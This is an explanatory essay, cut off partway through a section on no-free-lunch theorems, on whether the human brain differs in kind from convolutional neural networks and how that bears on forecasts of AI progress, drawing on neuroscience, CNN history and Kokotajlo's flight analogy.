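# Whether the human brain differs in kind from convolutional neural networks, and what that means for forecasts of AI progress

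## Brains, convolutional networks and forecasting priors

The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, the capacity to learn and carry out roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Researchers have compared brains with these networks since the 1940s. Since the early 2010s, much of this work has focused on the convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes an image in layers, each applying its own small set of learned weights at every position.

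Whether brains differ in kind from convolutional networks affects how far forecasters can extrapolate from past AI progress. Artificial networks have become more capable as engineers gave them more data and computation. If brains are broadly the same sort of network, they are an example of what further scaling can achieve, and their size gives a rough idea of how much scaling that would take. A forecaster with a special prior for brains assumes instead that they belong to a class of their own, which would make experience with artificial networks a poor guide to when, or whether, machines will match people.

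### Artificial neurons and how they learn

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and work in parallel. In a deep network, the outputs of each layer become the inputs of the next. Stacking layers would gain nothing without a nonlinear function such as f, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

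Training sets a network's weights by gradient descent. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and repeatedly adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. For example, a neuron with one weight, no bias and no nonlinearity multiplies its input by its weight. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the output is 1. If the right answer is 3 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (1 − 3)² = 4, and its slope with respect to the weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the weight by 0.4, to 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44.

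A real network does this for millions or billions of weights at once. Backpropagation computes the slopes by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed.

### One convolution by hand

A convolution uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are related, which a plain layer ignores because it connects every input to every neuron. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that only a few inputs feed each output, and the same weights are reused at many locations. The image below is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right. The filter is a grid of nine weights.

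```
  image           filter        feature map

0 0 0 1 1        -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1        -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1        -1  0  1         0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1
```

Starting at the top-left corner of the image, the convolution multiplies each filter weight by the pixel beneath it and adds the nine products. The pixels there are all zero, so the sum is 0. When the filter moves one pixel to the right, each of the three rows beneath it is 0, 0, 1, which contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the sum is 3. After another step to the right, each row is 0, 1, 1, and the sum is again 3. Moving the filter down doesn't change these sums because all the rows of the image are the same. For an image of width i and a filter of width k, the output has width i − k + 1, which here is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

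The resulting feature map has large values where the image brightens from left to right. Rotating the image by 90 degrees makes the edge horizontal. Each row under the filter then holds three equal pixels, so the −1 and the 1 cancel and the map is zero everywhere. The filter therefore detects vertical edges but not horizontal ones. It has nine weights, whereas a fully connected layer from 25 pixels to 9 outputs would need 225.

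Pooling then shrinks the map by keeping one number, often the largest, from each small window. If the edge had been one pixel further left, each row of the feature map would change from 0, 3, 3 to 3, 3, 0, but the largest value in the map would still be 3. The pooled output therefore shows that there is an edge but no longer depends on its exact position.

A CNN repeats these operations with many filters in each layer. Even without pooling, a neuron in a second layer of 3×3 filters depends on a 5×5 patch of the original image. The patch keeps growing with depth, so later layers can respond to parts of objects and then to whole ones. The network learns its filters through gradient descent instead of having them written by hand. Lindsay's 2020 review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, notes that the filters in the first layer typically become striped edge detectors.

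### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

The design of convolutional networks descends from experiments on cats. In 1958 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had been recording from one cell in a cat's visual cortex for hours when they slid a black dot into their projecting instrument. *The life of the cortical column* quotes Hubel as saying that the cell "went off like a machine gun". The cell was responding to the faint line that the edge of the glass slide cast on the retina, rather than to the dot.

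*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1962) describes 303 cells from forty anaesthetised cats. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 as simple. A simple cell fires when a bar or edge of a certain orientation falls on a certain spot, and turning the bar a few degrees can stop it firing. The other 70 were complex cells, which respond to a bar of a certain orientation anywhere within a wider region. To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells with the same orientation and slightly shifted positions, so that an edge anywhere in the region excites at least one of them. They called such wiring schemes "obviously tentative". The worked example above has the same two steps, with the filter acting as the simple cells and pooling as the complex cell.

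Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the proposal into a working program, described in *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980). The program alternated layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells", named after simple and complex cells, and repeated the pair several times, going well beyond what the cat recordings covered. All the S-cells in one plane shared the same input weights at shifted positions. The network learned without labels. Whenever an S-cell gave the strongest response in its neighbourhood, the program strengthened that cell's active inputs and copied the change to every other cell in the plane. Fukushima acknowledged that nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way, or by what mechanism they could. The weight sharing that defines a CNN therefore began as an engineering assumption, added to a biological model that Fukushima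 knew was incomplete.

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, kept the layout and replaced the learning rule with backpropagation. Their network read digits from American postal codes. It had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared weights. After three days of training on a workstation, using 9,840 example digits, it misread 3.4% of a test set.

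The breakthrough came more than twenty years later, in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a CNN, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. Programs in the contest sort photographs into a thousand categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network with five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million parameters, trained on 1.2 million images for five to six days on two graphics processors. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

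The prologue to the reprinted paper explains that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". Between the postal network and AlexNet, the number of parameters grew about 23,000-fold and the number of training examples about 120-fold. AlexNet also had new ingredients, including the max(0, z) function, which made training several times faster, and the random switching off of neurons during training, which kept the network from merely memorising its examples. But the core design was 23 years old, so forecasters who expect progress to come mostly from scale can fairly cite this episode as evidence.

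### The biological side

A biological neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells through molecules called neurotransmitters. These cross narrow junctions, called synapses, to reach the neuron's branching dendrites, where some excite it and others inhibit it. With enough excitation, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs down its axon and releases neurotransmitters onto the next cells. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections and runs on about 20 watts. It also describes neuromodulators, slower-acting chemicals that spread across whole regions and change how circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Standard artificial networks have no direct counterpart to them.

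In that article, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio of MIT calls artificial neurons "caricatures", and the historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 model behind them, in which a neuron is simply on or off, "complete rubbish". Cobb's example is a stretch-sensing cell in a maggot, which has 130 inputs and 200 outputs. It fires faster the further the body stretches, so it conveys an amount rather than a yes or no. This is a fair objection to the 1943 model but a weaker one to later models. Fukushima's cells already had graded outputs, which represented a real neuron's firing rate. A firing rate omits the timing of individual spikes and most of the cell's chemistry.

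Vision occupies a large part of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Signals from the eyes reach area V1 first. The ventral stream, the pathway for recognising objects, runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity reflects what object the animal is looking at. Cells further along this pathway respond to larger regions of the scene and more complicated shapes. Lindsay treats each block of convolution, nonlinearity and pooling in a CNN as a rough stand-in for one of these areas.

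A standard CNN passes signals only forward, whereas signals in the cortex also travel backward, from later areas to earlier ones, and sideways within each area. Lindsay therefore treats such networks as models of only the very first stages of seeing. Older models of the same family matched roughly the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of visual processing. For fair comparisons, Lindsay advises experimenters to flash a picture briefly and follow it immediately with a masking pattern, which cuts off much of the later processing.

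### What changes with transformers

CNNs became the standard models to compare with the brain for practical reasons. They came out of visual neuroscience, they have parts that correspond to known brain areas, and researchers can show the same photograph to a network and a monkey and compare their responses. After 2012 they could also recognize objects, which earlier models of the visual system mostly could not.

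The language models of 2026 use a different design, the transformer. It cuts its input into pieces, such as fragments of words or patches of an image. For each piece, it computes a score against every other piece, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from the other pieces in those proportions. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might draw heavily on "cat" and very little on "because". A CNN filter has a fixed reach and applies the same weights to every input once training ends, whereas a transformer's proportions depend on the content, and each piece can draw on distant pieces as directly as on adjacent ones.

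The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers notable both for their power and for "how un-brain-like they are", since they lack internal dynamics and any ability to tell time. A language model does, however, feed each word it produces back in as input, so its past output can affect what comes next. Like convolutional networks, transformers consist of layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and they reuse the same learned weights at every position. Engineers train both by gradient descent with backpropagation. The main difference is that transformers don't restrict interactions to neighbouring positions.

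Some questions in the debate concern only CNNs: whether a network's layers line up with the brain's visual areas from V1 to IT, whether the brain has anything like a shared filter, and whether forward-only processing explains a given visual error. A forecaster can learn little about language models from the answers. Other questions apply to any network that learns by gradient descent: whether synapses could do something equivalent to backpropagation, how much experience a learner needs, and whether spikes and chemistry add abilities that weighted sums cannot provide.

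### Three meanings of "different in kind"

Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by the phrase.

No one disputes that brains differ in kind from convolutional networks in the sense of having different parts, since cells with DNA and organelles are not numbers on a chip. But different parts can do the same job, as valves and transistors both did in radios. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo goes further and argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build.

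The claim that brains differ in kind from convolutional networks can also mean that brains run a different algorithm, either learning by a different rule or representing what they learn in a different form. Whether they do is an open question, and the evidence is mixed. A difference in algorithm would not settle what machines will be able to do, because different methods can produce the same result, as when a person and a pocket calculator multiply the same two numbers.

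Finally, a difference in kind can mean that brains can do some intellectual work that artificial networks can't learn to do. Only this claim bears directly on a forecast. Because forecasts have dates, the claim has to be about what networks can learn with the data, computation and money that people might actually have. A difference in algorithm can therefore matter indirectly. If the brain's way of learning needs a thousandth of the data, artificial networks may still gain the same abilities, but later. The size of such a gap depends on what counts as the brain's training. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers disagree on whether to include hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

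Arguments often shift from one meaning of "differs in kind" to another. In the same article, the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy goes from noting that artificial networks lack biological detail to saying that they have "no way to reason" as a brain does. Whether they can reason is a question about abilities rather than parts, so only the performance of AI systems can test it, and his claim looks much weaker now than when he made it. The lecture slides *What's "neural" about neural networks?* (Bialas, 2025) list further differences, including that human thought depends on a body and that organisms act from motives of their own. These differences matter to a forecaster once someone names a task that a machine will fail because of them.

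### Two senses of "prior"

The word "prior" is similarly confusing. In forecasting, it means the probability someone assigns to a claim before seeing the evidence in question. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) bases its forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on such probabilities. Epoch AI reports the paper's central result as an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, given that AGI had not yet been developed.

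Forecasters who see the same evidence can still reach different conclusions if their priors differ. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance that brains differ in kind from convolutional networks, and another gives 10%. A network then acquires an ability that was three times as likely to appear if brains do not differ in kind as if they do. By Bayes' rule, both forecasters divide their odds by three. The first goes from 1:1 to 1:3, or 25%, and the second from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 4%.

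In machine learning, by contrast, "prior" often means the assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data. The AlexNet paper argues that a model needs "lots of prior knowledge to compensate for all the data we do not have", and that a CNN has this knowledge because it assumes that nearby pixels are related and that image statistics are much the same everywhere. A clearer name for such assumptions is inductive bias, and convolution is a textbook example.

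Views about evolution can bear on both the brain's inductive bias and forecasts of AI progress. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, summarises a conversation with Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. Based on experience with machine learning, Shah doubted that evolution had "baked a lot" into the human brain. In the same sentence, Bergal reports Shah's estimate of roughly a 50% chance of AGI within two decades, through a broad training process that imitates how babies learn. Shah's doubt fits this forecast, since a brain with little built in would leave engineers less to rediscover.

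Whether infants are born with a lot of built-in structure is a separate question from whether brains are special. A forecaster can believe they are born with it and still give brains no special status, because engineers can build structure in too, as Le Cun and colleagues did by hand in the postal network. A forecaster can also think that the newborn cortex is close to a blank slate and still suspect that living cells learn in a way no chip will match.

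## The argument that brains need no special prior

Forecasters who give brains no special status usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. A brain is a network of fairly simple units, and experience sets most of the connections between them.
2. The cortex looks much alike from one area to the next, so a single way of learning probably serves sight, hearing, language and planning.
3. The human brain is an enlarged primate brain, so human abilities come largely from having more of the same tissue.
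4. Artificial networks become more capable as engineers make them bigger and train them for longer.
5. A big enough network with enough training should therefore reach human ability, unless someone can name a specific obstacle.

The conclusion is a default assumption rather than a strict consequence of the premises. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects networks to stop improving. Since AlexNet, few people have disputed that scale helps, but the claims about anatomy are more open to challenge.

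### A small genome and a large brain

The case that experience sets most of the brain's connections starts from the size of the genome. *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* (Hammond, 2026) compares the 3 billion base pairs in human DNA with the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Each base pair is one of four possibilities and so holds two bits, which makes about 6 billion bits. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, it would hold only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, too few to specify each connection individually.

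Following the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, Hammond concludes that brains learn most of what they can do "from scratch". In Byrnes's view, which Hammond calls somewhat iconoclastic, more than 90% of the brain's volume starts out much like an untrained artificial network. The brainstem and a few other systems work from birth and steer the rest.

The arithmetic allows for a lot of innate structure, though, because a genome could hold many short rules that each govern a large number of connections. Weight sharing, for example, is a rule that takes a line or two to write down (use the same filter everywhere), and it left the 1989 postal-code network with far fewer free parameters than connections.

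Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, defends nearly the strongest version of this idea. Cannell argues against "evolved modularity", the view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby that the mind is a collection of inherited programs, each for a particular problem such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. A universal learning machine starts with only a rough bias towards some models of the world over others, a reward system, and a general procedure for learning. In Cannell's account, a newborn brain has these and a small library of simple circuits, and it learns every significant mental skill.

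Cannell describes the cortex as a set of general-purpose processors. Each is a sheet of neurons that connect mainly to their neighbours. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to route information between the sheets. Cannell compares the sheets to convolutional networks, except that signals in the cortex also run in loops. The comparison applies to local wiring but not to weight sharing, because the cortex has no known mechanism for it.

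Cannell concedes that anatomists find the same specialised areas in the same places in every human brain, as they would if the brain had inherited modules. A reader's reply adds that damage to one area can cause a very specific disability, such as face blindness, and that the lost ability often never fully returns. But a general learner could produce the same layout if the nerves from the eyes always arrived in one place and the nerves from the ears in another. An experimenter would have to send the signals to a different area to tell these explanations apart.

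### Ferrets with visual input to the auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) did this with newborn ferrets. They cut the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for sound. Nerve fibres from the retina then grew into it, and it passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex. Once the ferrets had grown, the researchers showed them striped gratings at different angles and imaged activity in this cortex.

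In a normal visual cortex, cells that respond most to lines at the same angle sit together in patches, and the patches meet at points called pinwheels, around which every angle is represented. The rewired auditory cortex of four ferrets had both features. Its tuning to angle was as sharp as in the visual cortex of three normal ferrets, and recordings from individual cells (42 in rewired auditory cortex, 48 in normal visual cortex) showed the same. The map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced. The long-range connections within the rewired area had changed only partly from an auditory to a visual pattern.

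Four animals are enough to show that incoming signals can greatly shape the local circuit in the auditory cortex, though some of the cortex's original layout persisted in these animals.

The rewired tissue also guided behaviour. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a companion experiment in which ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets still recognised lights as lights when they had to rely mostly on the rewired pathway. After experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely lost the ability to detect light but could still detect sound.

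Makin and Krakauer admire these experiments but think people have concluded too much from them. Noticing a light takes only generic signal detection, so the behavioural test did not require the new orientation map. The auditory and visual areas were also alike to begin with. Both receive input from the thalamus in their fourth layer, amplify it through local loops and sharpen it by inhibiting neighbouring cells. Nobody knows what would have happened if the fibres had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout and does much of the planning.

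Even before rewiring, the ferret's auditory cortex is less purely auditory than the popular version suggests. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* maps neurons there that respond to light. Sharma and colleagues saw no visual activity when they imaged the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets, but imaging averages over many cells and could easily miss a scattered few.

Makin and Krakauer also reject the idea that cortex can take on an unrelated job, even in infancy. Most babies who have a stroke around birth grow up with lasting disabilities, which is hard to explain if spare cortex can learn anything. Language does sometimes survive damage to the left hemisphere, but it then relies on the matching areas on the right, which already take part in language in healthy people. Cannell cites brain scans in which blind people who find their way by clicking use their "visual" cortex to process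 the echoes. Makin and Krakauer argue that this activity may come from weak non-visual inputs that sighted people have too.

This criticism does not refute the whole premise. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by proposing that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive, which supports most of the claim that these areas share a common algorithm. Extending that claim from sensory cortex to all cortex is unsupported, and forecasters most need it to hold in the areas for language and planning. The ferret results also do not favour convolution over other designs. A transformer fits them at least as well, since it passes text, sound or image patches through a stack of nearly identical blocks.

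### Counting neurons

The claim that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain comes mainly from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, turns brain tissue into a liquid with cell nuclei spread evenly through it. They count the nuclei in small samples to calculate the total, and use a stain to identify the neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, gives human averages of 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, a typical share for a mammal.

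Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared these counts with rules fitted to primates in general. The human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with that many neurons. Its grey and white matter also have the expected volume, and its neurons divide between the cortex and the rest of the brain in the expected ratio. They conclude that the human brain is remarkable only for its total number of neurons. That total is about three times a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

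Being a primate makes a large difference to how many neurons a brain of a given weight has. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* compares a 68-gram pig brain with 2.2 billion neurons to a 62-gram bonnet monkey brain with 3.8 billion. Using brain weight as the measure of size would rank the two in the wrong order.

The same 2024 review cites three studies that put the average cortical neuron count at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, with individuals in each study differing by a factor of two or more. Nobody thinks that people at the top of this range have a different kind of mind from those at the bottom, so neuron count can only be a loose guide to ability.

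The proportions of the brain have changed as well. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* also finds that the human neocortex is as large as the primate rule predicts, but it puts the prefrontal share at nearly 30% in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and about 10% in small primates. It reports a higher ratio of glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells, to neurons in the human frontal cortex than in that of other monkeys and apes. Humans also carry a few gene duplicates that no living ape has. One of them, ARHGAP11B, increases the number of cells that produce cortical neurons, and another, SRGAP2C, makes synapses mature more slowly. The scaling account would predict more neurons and a longer period of learning, so these two genes do little to weaken it. A cell type found only in humans that does a job no other cell does would be a more serious problem for it.

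Whales are a possible counterexample. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that counts from thin slices of tissue give some whales and dolphins more cortical neurons than people have, while extrapolation from fractionator counts in related hoofed animals gives them a few billion at most. If the higher figures were right, the number of cortical neurons could not by itself explain what people can do.

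Even if the scaling account is entirely right, it shows only that the step from ape to human was mostly one of quantity. That step began with a working primate brain, including whatever tens of millions of years of selection had built into it. Neuron counts therefore don't measure how hard it is to get from an artificial network to the equivalent of a monkey brain.

### Shorty and Longs

Kokotajlo defends the default without relying much on anatomy. His 2021 essay is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It opens with an argument between two characters, Shorty and Longs, who are named after the timelines they expect. Shorty thinks human-level AI will come soon after engineers can train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Longs thinks this milestone has little to do with when human-level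 AI will come. Kokotajlo compares their argument to an imaginary one from the late 1800s about flying machines.

| | Brains and AI | Birds and flying machines |
|---|---|---|
| Shorty's case | Brains are giant neural networks, so giant neural networks could think | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so winged machines that do so could fly |
| Longs on method | Networks use backpropagation, while brains probably use something closer to strengthening connections between cells that fire together | Birds flap, while machines have fixed wings and propellers |
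| Longs on detail | Glial cells and the chemistry inside neurons may matter | Air seeping between feathers may matter, as may tiny eddies that birds sense |
| Longs on repair | Brains grow new neurons and reassign damaged areas | Birds grow new feathers and flesh |
| Shorty on key variables | Size and training time | Engine power and weight |
| Longs on mysteries | Nobody knows why brains learn from so little data | Nobody knows how birds soar without flapping, or how they steer |

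Kokotajlo copied several of the objections about brains word for word from a friend's comments on a draft, so they are not straw men. In both conversations, Longs adds that "lots of details to work out" is a huge understatement, because evolution needed billions of generations to work them out.

The historical Shorty was right. Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines had determined when people would fly, before looking up the Wright brothers' motor and finding that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. A research assistant then collected figures for engines through the period. The ratio rose steadily, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo infers that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

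He acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Many early engines left no record of their power or weight. Most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, which makes those engines look too heavy, perhaps by half. The bird-muscle line comes from a single species.

Kokotajlo argues that brute force makes design easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with a hundred times the power, but with that much power an inventor could stumble on many more workable designs. Computation helps in the same way, since a bigger network trained for longer can work with a cruder design. Engineers can also use computation to search automatically for better designs.

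One of his examples slightly weakens his argument. He imagines a craft with abundant power, a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it steady, but a low centre of gravity doesn't steady a craft that hangs from its rotors. Modern drones have roughly this shape, and they stay level because sensors and a small computer correct the motor speeds many times a second. Extra power simplified the wings but didn't solve the control problem.

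### Why a brain would look complicated anyway

Shorty's success with aeroplanes is only one case, but Kokotajlo also makes a more general argument. He asks what a brain would look like if transformative AI needed only a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained ten times as long. He gives five reasons why it would look exactly as it does now.

Evolved things are usually hard to understand, even when a simple design would do the same job. People in the Wright brothers' day still didn't understand many basic things about birds, and there is no complete theory of flapping flight even now. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would have trouble getting through the birth canal, so selection favours clever tricks that save space. It also favours instincts over learning from experience, because an animal with a childhood ten times as long has far more chances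 to be eaten before it breeds. The search for such tricks takes almost no extra resources, because millions of animals are living and dying anyway. A blank brain might also be highly capable but have no interest in reproducing, so much of the brain's intricacy may give an animal the right motives without adding to its abilities.

These are good reasons to expect the brain to be complex, whatever the prospects for AI. Two of them also create a problem for Shorty. If natural selection has produced a lot of ability from little tissue and little experience, a cruder network will have to be larger and train on more data to match it. Needing ten times more would hardly delay AI, but needing a million times more would. Kokotajlo leaves open how much more is needed, which he calls the amount of "special sauce" and considers the biggest uncertainty in forecasting AI.

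### The two-part test

The argument that Kokotajlo calls bogus runs as follows. The brain has some property X that matters to how it works, engineers don't know how to give X to a machine, and evolution took a very long time to produce it, so powerful AI must be far off. To repair it, a critic has to show two things:

- that AI probably needs X to reach the ability in question; and
- that X would stay out of reach for a good while after engineers have enough size and training time.

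Early aeroplanes flew despite using energy far less efficiently than birds, so efficiency fails the first part. Control meets the first part, since aeroplanes needed some way to steer and stay level, but it fails the second because inventors found one soon after they had good enough engines.

Some favourite examples of what makes brains special quickly fail this test. The brain uses remarkably little power, but a company can make up for a network's higher power use by buying more electricity. A critic who thinks that neuromodulators matter still has to name a task that a network without them can't learn. Kokotajlo thought that data efficiency was more likely to pass both parts of the test and sketched the argument for it, though he was not persuaded.

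In an online exchange titled *how do short-timeliners reason about the differences between brain and AI?*, the questioner asks why the brain's structures should be unnecessary, given that evolution produced them. One reply is that training produces whatever structure a task requires, much as evolution did. The questioner objects that evolution shaped the brain's architecture over generations, whereas training corresponds only to one individual's development. The objection is fair, because although engineers also choose architectures by trial and error, they have done so for decades, not aeons. Another reply is that some brain structure may be a workaround for neurons having to learn from local signals, whereas backpropagation can carry an error across the whole network. Neither reply proves that the brain's structures are dispensable, but together they show why a structure's presence in the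 brain is poor evidence that a machine needs it.

### The argument in numbers

Bayes' rule makes the core of this precise. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AGI is far off and a 70% chance that it is near. If it is far off, the brain would look as complicated as it does with probability 0.98. If it is near, the probability is 0.95, because evolution would have made a complicated brain anyway. After taking the brain's complexity into account, the chance that AGI is far off is

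(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.294 / 0.959 ≈ 0.31

The forecast has moved from 30% to 31%. The dozens of complications that a critic might cite from neuroscience aren't independent evidence, because one cause, natural selection under tight limits on energy and time, would produce all of them. If they were independent, ten of this strength would raise the forecast to about 37%.

The result depends on the two probabilities being close. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance that brains would be simpler in a near-AGI world would replace 0.95 with 0.70 and end up at about 38%. Evidence that passes the two-part test would change the estimate more. For example, networks might have stopped improving with size at a skill that AI can't do without. If such a plateau had a probability of 0.6 in the far case and 0.2 in the near case, observing it would raise the forecaster's estimate from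 30% to 56%.

Forecasters who expect AGI soon have to apply the same standard to their own evidence. A flexible auditory cortex in ferrets would not be very surprising if AGI were a century away, because animals benefit from a cortex that adapts to its inputs whether or not anyone can build one. The ferret result therefore justifies only a small update toward AGI arriving soon.

### Is flight a fair comparison?

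Kokotajlo calls the precedent of flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a study of other cases in which people tried to build something that nature already had. He picked flight before he had the data, so he can't be accused of fitting a theory to the graph, but he may still have picked an example that happens to favor his argument.

Fusion power is a less favorable example. The Sun shows that fusion works, and a Shorty of the 1950s could have named temperature as the key variable. Experimental reactors passed the temperature of the Sun's core decades ago, but no fusion power station exists. The Sun can sustain fusion at that temperature because of its enormous size and pressure, so its temperature was the wrong target. Enthusiasts can argue that better magnets will yet reduce fusion to a matter of one or two physical quantities, but a forecast based on the first plausible quantity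 would have been badly wrong.

Flight and intelligence also differ in how often they evolved. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, which suggests that it isn't very hard to evolve, whereas human-level intelligence evolved once. A defender of the analogy can reply that the parts of intelligence, such as memory, imitation and tool use, appeared many times in different animals. It is unclear whether to count the parts or the whole, and this seems to be a real gap in the analogy.

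The history of flight is also a little less tidy than the graph. People did recognise in advance that the key variable was an engine's power relative to its weight. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, from the late 1860s, notes that most people thought steam engines useless for flight because they weighed so much for their power. It also reports that the Aeronautical Society in London had given John Stringfellow a prize for a one-horsepower engine that weighed sixteen pounds. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed around 180 pounds, or fifteen pounds per horsepower. By the reported figures, Stringfellow had nearly matched that ratio more than thirty years earlier.

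The comparison may make Stringfellow's engine look better than it was. A small exhibition engine did not have to lift a person or carry fuel and water for a real flight, and the published power may have been too high. If the figure was roughly right, though, power-to-weight had stopped being the only obstacle well before anyone flew, and the delay came from scale, endurance or control.

### Are size and training time the key variables?

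Longs's best point may be "I don't think we know what the key variables are." Kokotajlo admits in an appendix that the essay gives no argument that size and training time are the key variables, and that he left both terms vague on purpose. Physics explains why power and weight matter for an aeroplane, since an engine has to produce enough thrust to keep its own weight in the air. There is no comparable theory of how many connections it takes to run a company or prove a theorem.

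Animals show how easily a forecaster can choose the wrong measure of size. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and the pig has a heavier brain than the monkey. Neuron counts are a better measure, but they were not available when people first made these comparisons, and the dispute over whales leaves some doubt about them too. A participant in the online exchange about brains and AI says that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, stored far more facts than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has connections. If that is right, brain size is a poor guide to when a particular ability will appear, since some abilities may come well before a network reaches the size of a brain and others well after.

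The default argument can still hold despite this, because it depends only on the general tendency for more computation to make the problem easier. But the brain's amount of computation becomes a less reliable milestone, because a forecaster can accept that scale helps and still have little idea whether human ability requires that amount or ten thousand times as much.

### What neuroscience can still contribute

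Kokotajlo objects to a pattern of argument that is more common in conversation than in careful work. He does not dismiss neuroscience altogether. Findings about the brain can still be relevant to a forecast in at least two ways.

They can change the estimate of how much computation a brain performs. If imitating one neuron took a thousand artificial ones, a network that seemed to match the brain in size would be a thousand times too small. Shorty's milestone would then come later, even if the extra machinery was neither mysterious nor impossible to copy.

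They can also identify a candidate for X precisely enough to test. For example, an engineer could check within a week the claim that networks without feedback fail to recognise half-hidden objects and that adding layers doesn't help. That is a claim about what a machine needs, whereas saying only that the brain has feedback connections is an appeal to complexity. Most of the interesting objections to the default are claims about what a machine needs, or can be turned into them, and whether they hold depends as much on experiments with artificial networks as on findings about the brain.

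## What learning theory says about built-in assumptions

According to learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, every successful learner needs built-in assumptions, and a learner with weaker ones usually needs more data. This supports part of the common claim that machines need the right starting assumptions about the world, which evolution gave brains and engineers don't know how to copy. But the theory doesn't imply that only brains can have good assumptions.

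### No free lunch

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and all of them tasted bad. The other two could each taste good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes. The table counts the mistakes for two possible guesses.

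| True taste of the two untried kinds | Mistakes if the guess is bad, bad | Mistakes if the guess is good, bad |
|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1 |
| bad, good | 1 | 2 |
| good, bad | 1 | 0 |
| good, good | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four guesses gets half the kinds wrong on average, which is no better than tossing a coin.

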